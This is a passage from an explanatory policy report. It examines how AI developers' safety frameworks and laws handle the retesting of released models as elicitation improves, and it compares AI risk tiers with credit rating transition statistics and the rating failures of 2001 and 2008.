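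The Frontier Governance Framework goes further. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will carry out a new risk assessment and update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if any of these applies:

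- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice.

Whether Larch's progress would require an update depends on whether "capabilities" means what the weights can do under the developer's own tests, which has not changed, or what users can get out of the model, which has gone from 9 networks to 26. OpenAI's view that any one-time test gives only a lower bound favours the broader meaning. Under the framework, OpenAI must also record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold, and it could list better scaffolds or cheaper computation there.

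The six-monthly check covers only the "most capable" models, so a model drops out of it as OpenAI releases better ones, even if many people still use it. The exception for an upcoming release similarly leaves out the old model, which remains as dangerous as it was. For older models, OpenAI relies on the general rule about undermined assumptions and on lighter tests that it "may from time to time" run when it updates a model or suspects that the risk has changed.

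### Google and the other developers

Google DeepMind says its framework includes protocols to detect dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle", which would include the years after release. Its more specific commitments are to check new versions for material gains and to review its safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks are manageable, before launching a model that has reached a critical level. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that the company would extend these reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities. The announcement, which Google updated in April 2026 for version 3.1, contains no schedule for retesting models that are already public.

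Google's frontier safety framework used to be firmer about what should happen after release. In version 2.0, Google said it would update a safety case through adversarial testing and by revising its understanding of the threats. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that version 3.0 changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring".

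Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%. Three of the criteria bear directly on released models:

| Criterion | Best scores | Companies at 10% or below |
|---|---|---|
| States how often the company will run tests | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | 7 of 12 |
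| Describes how improvements after training affect capability assessments | Anthropic 50%, Microsoft 50% | 7 of 12 |
| Monitors changes outside the model, such as attackers' abilities and the falling cost of elicitation | Google DeepMind 50%, Meta 25% | 10 of 12 |

Anthropic scored 100% because it had both a time interval and a computing trigger. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Microsoft made the most direct commitment on elicitation, promising to re-evaluate models at least every six months to assess progress from fine-tuning, tools and other post-training improvements.

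Some of these scores describe rules that have since changed. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's policy before version 3.0, and the rule that earned the only perfect score for test frequency no longer exists. Microsoft also revised its framework in 2026, so its six-monthly commitment may have changed. The scores measure whether a company has written down a commitment, which is weaker evidence than a record of keeping it, because a company may fail to do the tests it promised or test old models often without promising to.

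### Why developers moved away from fixed triggers

Anthropic's original policy set a three-month interval between tests. In October 2024, Anthropic doubled it to six months because teams were prioritizing frequent tests over thorough ones and had too little time to improve their methods. In the same revision, it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, arguing that they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

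Anthropic has applied similar reasoning to its reports. Version 3.4 introduced the coverage date so that staff would not have to add very recent changes to a report at short notice. The company wants these reports to be more thorough than the system cards it publishes with new models, and to stay useful for several months.

OpenAI says that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, so it releases them more often. It therefore needs automated tests it can run quickly, along with occasional slower studies to check the results. The same advances also weaken the case for a trigger based on training computation, since a model can improve a great deal with relatively little of it.

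*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes Anthropic's concern that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause in development. A developer could put off a retest for the same reason if it expects a result that would require such measures. Attaching fewer automatic consequences to a report makes it easier for a company to be frank about risk, but it also means that an unfavourable finding obliges the company to do less.

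Williams and Freund were critical of version 3.0 at first but became more positive after studying it. They valued the reports for covering internal models and for explaining why Anthropic had decided to proceed. They also noted that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

These arguments support flexible methods and enough time to test properly, but they are much weaker reasons for dropping the rule about six months of elicitation gains. That rule did not fix any particular test in advance or require Anthropic to measure the size of the gains. The company could have kept it alongside the regular reports, as a requirement to retest old models with current methods.

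### What the laws add

Most of the EU AI Act's risk tiers depend on how people use a system. The Act bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and imposes strict requirements on high-risk ones, such as ranking job applicants or judging whether someone should get a loan. The same model could be part of a high-risk system at a recruitment agency and a minimal-risk one at a bakery. A new purpose can move a system between these tiers even if its capabilities stay the same, but a better scaffold does not. After a substantial modification, the provider of a high-risk system must repeat the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

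Better elicitation does not move a model into the separate systemic-risk class either, since that depends on training computation. Capability matters through the Code of Practice, which a developer can sign to help show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI presents its rules on undermined assumptions and six-monthly checks as how it follows the Code. In a dispute about whether a user's scaffold counts as a material change, the Code's wording would matter more than OpenAI's summary.

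According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), the Code also requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, include a changelog with each update describing how and why the framework changed, and give the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has similarly required large developers that materially change their frameworks to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can meet these particular duties without retesting any model.

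SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, but a scaffold built by a third party would not trigger this requirement. The law also provides for quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models.

The main protection for released models in California comes from the developer's own promises. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised to retest every model twice a year could be fined for missing a date. It would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise to retest "as needed". The law therefore gives companies a reason to avoid specific promises, even though these are more valuable to the public.

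New York's RAISE Act also builds on the companies' frameworks, according to Williams and Freund, so the wording of those frameworks matters there too. This reliance on company frameworks could spread to federal law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI published a proposal in June 2026 to write several state laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, into federal law.

### Changes to the tiers and policies themselves

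Companies have changed the thresholds they retest models against, as well as their retesting schedules. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model crossed the lower one if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.0 kept only a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if it observed or expected a doubling in the rate of AI progress that was plausibly due to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration. A model that could do an entry-level researcher's job would have crossed a threshold in 2025 but might not cross one now.

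Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the thresholds. It dropped version 2.2's list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards after further study, which contained only cyber operations. Breaking into all 40 practice networks would not by itself put Larch over any of the policy's four current thresholds. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals and suggested that Anthropic might now consider such risks unlikely to be catastrophic.

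Google has both loosened and tightened its definitions. Version 2.0 of its framework defined one research threshold as substantially accelerating progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. Version 3.0 removed the number and the dates, and merged two cybersecurity thresholds into one. Flynn and colleagues called the new definitions "sharpened". Version 3.1 then added the tracked capability levels. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, these levels trigger a proportionate assessment when risks become significant, before a model reaches a critical level.

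OpenAI now has two sets of risk labels, High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework and three numbered tiers in the newer Frontier Governance Framework. For cybersecurity and biology, Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical, and Tier 1 covers less capable models. The newer framework also has tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory. It includes manipulation as a risk, a year after OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework.

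An outsider who relies on the companies' explanations will miss many such changes. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks and compared each change with what the company had published about it. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, who must act, what triggers the action or how strong the obligation is. The eight revisions that came with some explanation contained 392 material changes. For 64% of these, a reader of the explanation alone could not tell that the particular commitment had changed in the direction it did. The figure falls to 30% if a mention of the general type of commitment is counted as enough.

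Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If they are included, just under half of all material changes weakened a commitment. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. By the strict standard, their explanations failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones.

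Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for the change from version 2.2 to 3.0, which was its largest and removed the fourfold trigger. Zhu found 86 material changes in that revision. Anthropic did not fully identify 58 of them in its explanation, and it omitted 27 even by the lenient standard. The omitted changes included the removal of the list that had contained cyber operations.

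Zhu's percentages are less certain than the individual examples. Anthropic's Claude, a language model, did the first round of coding, and other runs and versions of Claude did the reliability checks. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no other person coded the changes independently. Two of the checking models scored only about 0.6 for agreement with the final codes on whether a company had announced a change, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial, so they affect the 64% more than the 30%.

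The result also depends on how finely one divides a policy. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the strict figure fell from 64% to 49% and the lenient one from 30% to 20%. One cannot tell from these figures why a company left something out, and weakening a commitment may still be sensible if the original was a poor measure of risk.

Zhu recommends requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Current law requires less. California requires a justification, and the EU requires a changelog that can describe changes in general terms. With a full list, someone tracking a model's tier could tell whether a new result came from the model or from a revised definition, and would know when a company had dropped a promise to retest.

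## How often do credit ratings change, and could AI tiers be tracked the same way?

In an average year, about 72% of the companies that S&P rates keep the same credit rating. AI developers have no shared record of how often released systems move between risk tiers. They could build one using rating agencies' methods, but it wouldn't give reliable rates soon because there are too few AI systems and they are too similar to each other.

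The credit figures come mainly from a yearly study by S&P Global. The edition for 1981 to 2024 covers 23,831 organisations, of which 3,556 defaulted. S&P Global Ratings' *This Week In Credit* (2026) dates the next edition to 18 March 2026. That edition adds a year in which defaults fell by 19%, according to S&P Global, but one more year makes little difference to averages over four decades.

### How S&P builds a transition matrix

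S&P starts with every issuer that has a rating on 1 January. It calls this group a static pool because the membership stays fixed. At the end of the year, S&P compares each issuer's rating with the one it had at the start. The pool for 2024 contained 6,815 issuers:

| Result after one year | Issuers in 2024 | Share in 2024 | Average share, 1981–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rating | 5,223 | 76.6% | 71.7% |
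| Upgrade | 656 | 9.6% | 8.5% |
| Downgrade | 398 | 5.8% | 10.9% |
| Default | 130 | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Rating withdrawn | 408 | 6.0% | 7.4% |

S&P may withdraw a rating after a company merges with another or repays its debt. Each January it forms a new pool from the remaining issuers and the newly rated ones, then repeats the comparison, so an issuer that stays rated for ten full years counts ten times. Over 44 years the pools add up to about 197,000 issuer-years.

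These figures include even the smallest change, such as a move from BBB+ to BBB, which S&P calls one notch. A transition matrix usually groups the notches into classes, so BBB+, BBB and BBB− all count as BBB. Each row shows where the issuers that started in one class were a year later. S&P's averages for 1981 to 2024, in per cent and rounded to one decimal place, are:

| From | AAA | AA | A | BBB | BB | B | CCC/C | Default | Withdrawn |
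|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 87.3 | 8.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| AA | 0.5 | 87.7 | 7.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| A | 0.0 | 1.5 | 89.4 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| BBB | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 87.3 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.7 |
| BB | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 78.9 | 6.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 9.2 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 75.2 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 12.4 |
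| CCC/C | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 13.2 | 45.1 | 26.1 | 15.0 |

Most rating changes are to a neighbouring class, and issuers in the higher classes change class less often. Of the issuers that began a year at BBB, for example, 87.3% were still rated BBB at the end, 3.1% had risen to A, 3.2% had fallen to BB and 0.1% had defaulted.

In an average year, 1.7% of investment-grade issuers fell below BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, and 2.0% of lower-rated issuers rose to BBB− or higher. S&P also publishes an outlook for each rating, which indicates the direction it is more likely to move. Verallia, a French maker of glass packaging, had a BBB− rating with a negative outlook before S&P lowered it to BB+ in March 2026.

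A matrix omits some rating changes and any differences in risk within a class. If S&P lowers an issuer from A to BBB in May and restores the A in October, the matrix shows no change. Sheridan (2026), using the edition that covers 2025, gives a five-year default rate of 2.31% for issuers at BBB−, while the earlier edition's figure for the whole BBB class is 1.42%. The range within an AI tier could be even wider. Larch, whose threshold was 20 practice networks, would have been in the same tier whether it scored 2 or 19.

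In S&P's records, 14.8% of defaults came after S&P had stopped rating the issuer. S&P tries to find these defaults and adds them to every pool to which the issuer had belonged, because leaving them out would make ratings look more reliable than they were. In its own example, an issuer gets a BB rating in mid-1986, falls to B in 1988, loses its rating in 1990 and defaults in 1993. The default counts against BB in the pools for 1987 and 1988, and against B in the pools for 1989 and 1990. Similarly, an AI developer may stop offering an open-weight model while other people continue to run and improve their copies.

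Downgrade and upgrade rates also vary widely from year to year, so the 44-year averages would have been poor predictions for 2020 and 2021. S&P downgraded 18.45% of issuers in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and upgraded only 2.74%. In 2021 it downgraded 5.43% and upgraded 10.14%.

How often ratings change depends on what an agency rates as well as when. KBRA, a smaller agency, reports that 8.1% of its ratings rose and 2.3% fell over one-year periods between 2011 and 2025. S&P downgraded 9.7% of issuers in an average year from 2011 to 2024, so the choice of years does not explain the gap. According to KBRA's *Global Rating Stability and Transition Study*, its figures include individual securities and transactions as well as issuers, which may partly explain the difference. The rates in a matrix for AI systems would similarly depend on whether it counted models, products built on them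 or every fine-tuned version.

### How well an old rating ranks issuers

A rating can stay the same and still become less informative. S&P measures this with the Gini ratio, which shows how well ratings rank issuers by their risk of default. The calculation has three steps:

1. Order all the issuers in a pool from the lowest rating to the highest.
2. Moving up this order, plot the share of all defaults against the share of all issuers reached so far.
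3. Divide the area between this curve and a diagonal line by the area that a perfect ranking would produce.

The diagonal represents ratings with no information about default. On 1 January 2024, 5% of issuers were in the CCC/C class, and they accounted for 75% of the year's defaults among rated companies. Together, the B and CCC/C classes contained 31% of issuers and accounted for 98% of defaults. The curve therefore rises steeply at the start, and S&P's Gini ratio for the year was 89.4%, on a scale where random ratings score zero and perfect ratings score 100%.

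Over longer periods, S&P compares the same starting ratings with all the defaults in the following years. It ignores any later upgrades or downgrades, so the result shows how well a rating would work if nobody updated it. The weighted averages for 1981 to 2024 were:

| Years after the rating | All issuers | Financial companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.9% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| 3 | 75.1% | 70.4% | 71.9% |
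| 5 | 71.7% | 63.9% | 68.5% |
| 7 | 69.2% | 59.7% | 66.0% |

A seven-year-old rating still contains a lot of information, but clearly less than a new one. Ratings of financial companies lose information faster, although there are fewer defaults among them, so those figures are less certain.

A high Gini ratio would not be enough for AI tiers, because ratings can rank issuers correctly while the risk attached to each rating changes. The default rate in the CCC/C class was 49.5% in 2009 and 11.0% in 2021, and S&P says its ratings do not imply a specific probability of default. The choice of safeguards, however, depends on how dangerous a system actually is. If better scaffolds raised every model's capabilities by the same amount, the models would stay in the same order while several crossed the threshold.

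### Ratings in the years before default

S&P's records also show that ratings fell as issuers approached default. Seven years before default, the median rating was B+, well below investment grade. It fell to B− nine months before default and to CCC about one month before. Among issuers that defaulted in the three years to 2024, the median reached CCC+ about a year before default and CCC two months before.

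The typical rating fell before the default, which is encouraging, but much of the fall came so late that an investor with a long-term loan would have had little time to respond. Financial companies that defaulted had a median rating of BBB− seven years earlier, so investors initially had less warning about them. Investors had hardly any warning about some issuers, such as Silicon Valley Bank, which was rated BBB+ a year before it failed in March 2023.

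Looking back from defaults also makes the warning seem clearer than it was. Only 2.9% of issuers in the B class default within a year, so a fall to B− doesn't show that default is nine months away. Judging a warning sign requires counting the issuers that showed it and did not default. Likewise, unless a register includes the AI models whose scores rose close to a threshold but never crossed it, nobody can tell how well coming close predicts crossing.

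### Estimating how often ratings change

S&P's yearly comparison uses the cohort method. Jerhot's *Analyzing Rating Transitions and Rating Drift with Continuous Observations* gives its formula as *N*ᵢⱼ ÷ *N*ᵢ, where *N*ᵢ is the number of issuers that started in class *i* and *N*ᵢⱼ is the number of those that ended in class *j*. The method is simple, but it discards the dates of changes within the year and assigns zero probability to any move that nobody has yet observed.

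*Analyzing rating transitions and rating drift with continuous observations* (Lando and Skødeberg, 2002) compares the cohort method, which uses only the ratings at the start and end of each period, with a continuous-time method that uses the exact date of every change. The continuous-time method calculates a yearly rate for each kind of move by dividing the number of moves from one class to another by the total years issuers spent in the first class. The analyst puts these rates in a matrix Λ, sets the diagonal so that each row adds up to zero, and calculates the transition matrix for *t* years as *e*^(Λ*t*). The result accounts for every route between two classes, including routes through other classes.

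To see the difference, suppose 10 issuers start the year rated A and 20 start rated BBB. At the end of June, one A issuer falls to BBB and one of the original BBB issuers defaults. Nothing else changes.

No A issuer defaulted, so the cohort method gives a zero probability that an A issuer defaults within a year. Under the continuous-time method, one issuer fell from A to BBB over the 9.5 years that issuers spent in total at A, which gives a rate of 1 ÷ 9.5, or about 0.105 per year. One issuer defaulted from BBB over the 20 years that issuers spent in total at BBB, including half a year for the one that fell from A, so the default rate is 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05 per year. An issuer could fall to BBB and then default within the same year, and the estimated chance of this is about 0.25%.

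*Confidence sets for continuous time rating* credits Lando and Skødeberg with showing that this approach gives meaningful estimates for rare moves, but stresses the need to assess how precise those estimates are. In the example, the 0.25% depends on two events, so the true figure could be many times higher or lower.

The continuous-time method would have one advantage for AI systems, because developers replace models quickly and some may not stay in use for a full calendar year. The cohort method would leave out a model released in February and retired in November, but the continuous-time method would count its nine months of use.

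The method is hard to apply because it requires knowing when a system changed tier. Maehlmann's *Estimation of rating class transition probabilities with incomplete data* describes the same problem in banks' internal ratings. A bank may review a safe borrower once every two years and a risky one several times a year. If a review finds that a borrower belongs in a lower class, the bank knows only that the change happened sometime since the previous review. Neither of the standard methods handles such data properly.

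AI tiers have the same timing gap. If Larch tests below the threshold in January and above it a year later, it could have crossed in any month between. It could also have crossed before the first test, if that test missed what users could already do with it. A register of tier changes alone would record only the date the crossing was detected.

### Does only the present rating matter?

Many calculations with a transition matrix assume that an issuer's future rating depends only on its present rating. This assumption, called the Markov property, allows an analyst to predict several years of rating changes by multiplying the one-year matrix by itself.

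The assumption works fairly well for averages. Cubing S&P's one-year matrix predicts that 67.3% of BBB issuers will be at BBB after three years, and S&P observed 68.1%. The assumption is weaker for individual issuers. Lando and Skødeberg tested whether an issuer's previous rating and its time in the present class affect its chance of moving. They found that issuers recently downgraded to a rating are more likely to be downgraded from it than issuers that were upgraded to it. This effect seems to fade after about 30 months.

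Issuers also differ in ways that their ratings do not capture. Frydman and Kadam (2002), in *Estimation in the continuous time mover-stayer model*, therefore allowed for some bonds that tend to change rating and others that tend to keep it. They also noted that newly issued bonds are less likely to change rating. The average rate of change for a rating class may therefore describe few of its members well.

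It is unclear whether AI tiers would show the same momentum. A model that has just crossed one threshold might soon cross another, because the scaffold that helped it is still improving and more people are now working on it. Or the new method may already have produced most of its gains, so a recent move would make another less likely. To find out, researchers would need each system's earlier tiers and the dates it entered them.

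### A three-tier example for AI

Suppose a regulator uses three tiers, Low, Medium and High, and has somehow learned the true yearly rates of movement between them. Each year, 20% of Low systems come to belong in Medium and 2% in High. Of the Medium systems, 15% come to belong in High. No system moves down. These numbers are invented, but they show what a matrix can do:

| From | Low | Medium | High |
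|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Medium | 0% | 85% | 15% |
| High | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A Low system can reach High within two years by three routes:

- It stays in Low for a year and then jumps to High: 0.78 × 0.02 = 1.56%.
- It moves to Medium in the first year and to High in the second: 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%.
- It jumps to High in the first year and stays there: 2%.

The total is 6.56%, or about 6.6%. Doubling the yearly 2% would suggest only 4%, because it would miss the systems that pass through Medium. Repeating the calculation gives the position of a group that all started in Low:

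| Years since the first assessment | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 20.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 60.8% | 32.6% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 47.5% | 39.9% | 12.7% |
| 5 | 28.9% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

If nobody reviewed these systems, all of them would still have Low safeguards. After two years, 39% would belong in a higher tier, and after five years more than a quarter would belong in High.

Momentum would change the result. Suppose a system that has just moved from Low to Medium has a 30% chance of reaching High in the following year, twice the usual rate for Medium. The second route then contributes 6% instead of 3%, and the share in High after two years rises to 9.6%. A regulator using the simple matrix would underestimate the number of High systems by almost a third.

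The assumption that no system moves down makes the arithmetic easier, but over several years it could overstate how many systems belong in High.

### Why a quiet year proves little

Nobody knows the yearly rates at which AI systems change tiers, and a small register would reveal them slowly. If a register contained 20 Low systems and none were reclassified in a year, that would be only weak evidence that tiers are stable.

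If each of the 20 systems has the same probability *p* of changing tier in a year, and the systems change independently, the chance that none changes is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is 13.9%, so a year with no changes is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true yearly rate of about 14%. At that rate, the regulator would normally see two or three reclassifications a year, and a year with none would be due to chance.

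To rule out an annual rate above 2% with the same confidence, the register would need to cover 149 systems and record no reclassifications in a year. METR found nine developers with capability thresholds in their policies. If each had five released models in use, there would be 45 systems in total, and a year without reclassifications would still be consistent with a true rate as high as 6.4%.

Collecting data for longer helps only if the rate stays constant. Following twenty systems for five years without seeing a change would lower the upper limit on the rate to about 3%. But elicitation methods from the first year may be a poor guide to those in the fifth, particularly if the trend AISI found continues and newer models gain more from extra computation. S&P can reasonably combine data from 1985 and 2015 because companies still default by failing to pay what they owe, but a regulator might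 not be able to combine AI data collected even three years apart.

These limits also assume that every system had a proper review. If the developers relied on old scores, the absence of reclassifications would not be evidence of stability.

### What AI systems lack

Statistics on tier changes need a common scale, but developers set different thresholds. One system may also have different tiers for biology, cybersecurity and automated research, whereas a company has a single overall rating from S&P. Combining these tiers in one matrix would produce an average with no clear meaning. A regulator could instead map each developer's thresholds onto shared levels for each type of risk, but assessors would disagree about some of the matches.

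Default also has no good equivalent in AI. S&P dates a default to the earliest of several events, including a missed payment, a bankruptcy filing and the announcement of an exchange offering creditors less than the issuer promised. S&P has to judge whether such an exchange reflects financial distress, and distressed exchanges made up 59.3% of defaults in 2024. Even so, outsiders can usually see when investors did not get what they were owed, and they can use thousands of such events to check whether low ratings predicted default.

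An AI system can belong in the highest tier and go years without causing a catastrophe, because nobody has tried to misuse it or because the safeguards worked. If a system already in the highest tier did cause a catastrophe, that would not prove the tier was wrong. Calculating a Gini ratio would also require a number of catastrophes, and no regulator would want to wait for them.

The best substitute may be a later, more demanding test. An assessor could test a sample of released systems each year with the best elicitation methods then available and count how many had crossed a threshold. This would measure how often the original tier stopped matching elicited capability. It would be a weaker measure of actual harm, since models with excellent biology scores gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory trial. The test could also miss capabilities that users have found, so the count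 would be a lower bound.

Another problem is that AI systems are not independent of one another, and neither are companies. If the ratings of S&P's issuers changed independently, the yearly downgrade rate in a pool of average size, about 4,500 issuers, would have a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. The actual standard deviation was 3.4 points, which is what chance would produce in a pool of only 85 independent issuers. Changes in the mix of companies explain part of this variation, but recessions and crises also lower many ratings at once.

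AI systems may be more closely linked. A new scaffold can spread as quickly as people can download it and may raise the capabilities of many models in the same week. Several products may use one underlying model, and hundreds of fine-tuned versions may come from the same open-weight original. Suppose the 20 systems in the register belong to five families whose members always change tier together. A year without a reclassification would then be consistent with a true yearly reclassification rate of up to 45%, instead of 14%.

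More entries would therefore not necessarily solve the problem. Adding 100 versions of the same model would make the register look more informative, but regulators would learn little from them. To learn the typical rate, they would need to observe many separate improvements in elicitation, spread over several years.

### What a public register would have to record

A register would be useful well before it could support a reliable matrix. Changes in test scores give more information than changes in tier, because a score can double without crossing a threshold. For each system, the register would need to contain:

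- **Identity.** The exact version of the model, the model it came from, and whether outsiders can download its weights.
- **Tiers.** A separate tier for each type of risk, with the version of the policy that defines it and the nearest level on a common scale.
- **Every review.** The date and result, even if the tier stayed the same, and whether the reviewer ran new tests or relied on old ones.
- **Test conditions.** The score and threshold, along with the scaffold, tools, fine-tuning, computing budget and number of attempts.
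- **The reason for a change.** New weights, a change around the system, a late discovery or a new definition of the tier, with a shared label when one cause affects several systems.
- **Later events.** Serious incidents, results from outside testers, and the date on which the developer stopped offering the system.

Recording unchanged results is normal in finance. Of about 155,770 rating actions that KBRA had taken by the end of 2025, 88.5% confirmed the existing rating. In AI, such entries would show whether a tier stayed the same because a new test supported it or because nobody had retested the system. They would not solve Maehlmann's problem, since the exact date of a crossing would still be unknown, but the dates of the last test below the threshold and the first test above it would narrow the range.

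Suppose Larch's developer had also reviewed it in July. Its entries for cybersecurity might read:

| Date | Test conditions | Networks entered, out of 40 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Plain prompt, command line, one attempt | 9 | Lower tier |
| July | New scaffold, two more tools, one attempt | 18 | Lower tier confirmed |
| Following January | Same scaffold and tools, 50 attempts | 22 | Higher tier |

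In a transition matrix, Larch would appear as a single move. The register would also show that by July Larch's score had doubled and was two networks short of the threshold. The reason for the move would be mixed, because the scaffold was new but users could already have paid for 50 attempts when the developer released the model.

The register should include every released system above some agreed size or level of use, from the day of release. If developers could choose which systems to enter, or add them only after a reclassification, the rates would be meaningless. The register should also keep retired systems, for the same reason that S&P keeps looking for defaults after it withdraws a rating. It would have to allow corrections too. In each edition, S&P recalculates its figures back to the end of 1980 and fixes any errors it finds, so readers should not compare the same pool across editions.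 An AI register could avoid this problem by keeping the original entry next to the corrected one, which would also preserve evidence of what the developer believed at the time.

Some of the information in a public register of AI tiers could help attackers. If an entry named the scaffold that had just moved a public model past a threshold, attackers would know what to download. The register could publish the tier and review dates promptly, but give the full test conditions only to regulators and approved assessors until the developer had strengthened the safeguards. Developers cannot add safeguards to copies of open-weight models that people already have, so the case for withholding the test conditions of those models would depend on whether attackers already knew the method.

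## Why were credit ratings changed too late in 2001 and 2008?

Rating agencies monitor a rating for as long as it is in force, yet they changed some of their most important ratings too late. They deliberately favored stable ratings and had too few staff to monitor old ones. For mortgage securities, they also underestimated how many loans could default together and did not apply improved models to existing ratings. This last failure most resembles current practice in AI, where developers work on better tests for new models but rarely promise to run them on old ones.

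### Three late warnings

The American energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. The three largest rating agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, had all rated it investment grade until 28 November. According to *Berating agencies*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, critics accused the agencies of downgrading Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom too slowly.

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, when all three agencies still rated it in the A range. In an average year, only about 0.1% of S&P's A-rated issuers default.

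The third case involved thousands of ratings. A residential mortgage-backed security is a bond that pays investors from a pool of home loans. The bank that creates it divides the pool's income into slices, called tranches, and pays them in order. The tranche paid first is the safest and usually gets an AAA rating, while the one paid last takes losses first, which protects the others. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) combines tranches from many pools, often ones rated BBB, and divides their income in the same way.

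According to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), house prices peaked in 2006. By January 2007, borrowers had fallen behind on nearly 10% of subprime loans, which lenders make to people with weak credit records. S&P still issued more than 1,500 new ratings of mortgage securities in the first week of July 2007.

On 10 July, Moody's announced rating actions on 399 subprime securities, nearly all of them downgrades, and S&P warned that it might downgrade 612. Two days later, S&P downgraded 498 of them. Both agencies had already downgraded several hundred mortgage securities that year, but over six months. On 30 January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 8,200 mortgage securities and CDOs in one day.

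Some AAA ratings lasted only months. Both agencies gave that rating to three tranches of a CDO called Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1 in April 2007. Six months later, most of the CDO's tranches were rated below investment grade, and the AAA tranches eventually became worthless. The subcommittee used data from BlackRock Solutions to show how many AAA mortgage securities had fallen below investment grade by February 2010:

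| Year of issue | Backed by subprime loans | Backed by fixed-rate loans to borrowers with good credit |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 11% | 3% |
| 2005 | 53% | 39% |
| 2006 | 93% | 81% |
| 2007 | 91% | 92% |

Among companies that S&P rates AAA, well under 1% fall below investment grade in an average year.

### Waiting until a change looks permanent

Agencies say they rate companies "through the cycle", which means judging a borrower over good times and bad instead of by its present condition. Moody's says these ratings measure the risk of default over a long period and change only when the agency is confident that a change in a company's risk is likely to be permanent.

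In *How rating agencies achieve rating stability* (2004), Altman and Rijken compared agencies' ratings with ratings predicted by a statistical model. The agencies gave less weight to short-term signs of trouble than models that predict default within one year do. This longer-term focus explained part of the ratings' stability, but the way agencies changed their ratings explained more. They waited until the gap between their rating and the predicted one passed a certain size, and then closed only part of it.

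Altman and Rijken (2005), in *The Impact of the Rating Agencies' Through-the-cycle Methodology on Rating Dynamics*, estimated that agencies closed 70% of the gap when downgrading and 60% when upgrading. The whole through-the-cycle approach made a rating change 3.5 times less likely than it would be with ratings based on a company's risk over the next year.

Suppose an agency acts only when the gap between a company's rating and its present condition reaches three notches, and then closes 70% of that gap. A company rated A weakens until its condition fits BBB+, two notches lower, and the agency does nothing. The company then weakens to BB+, five notches below A and just below investment grade. The agency cuts the rating by three or four notches, to BBB or BBB−, which is still investment grade. If the company doesn't recover, the agency will probably have to downgrade it again. This helps to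 explain why Lando and Skødeberg found that one downgrade makes another more likely.

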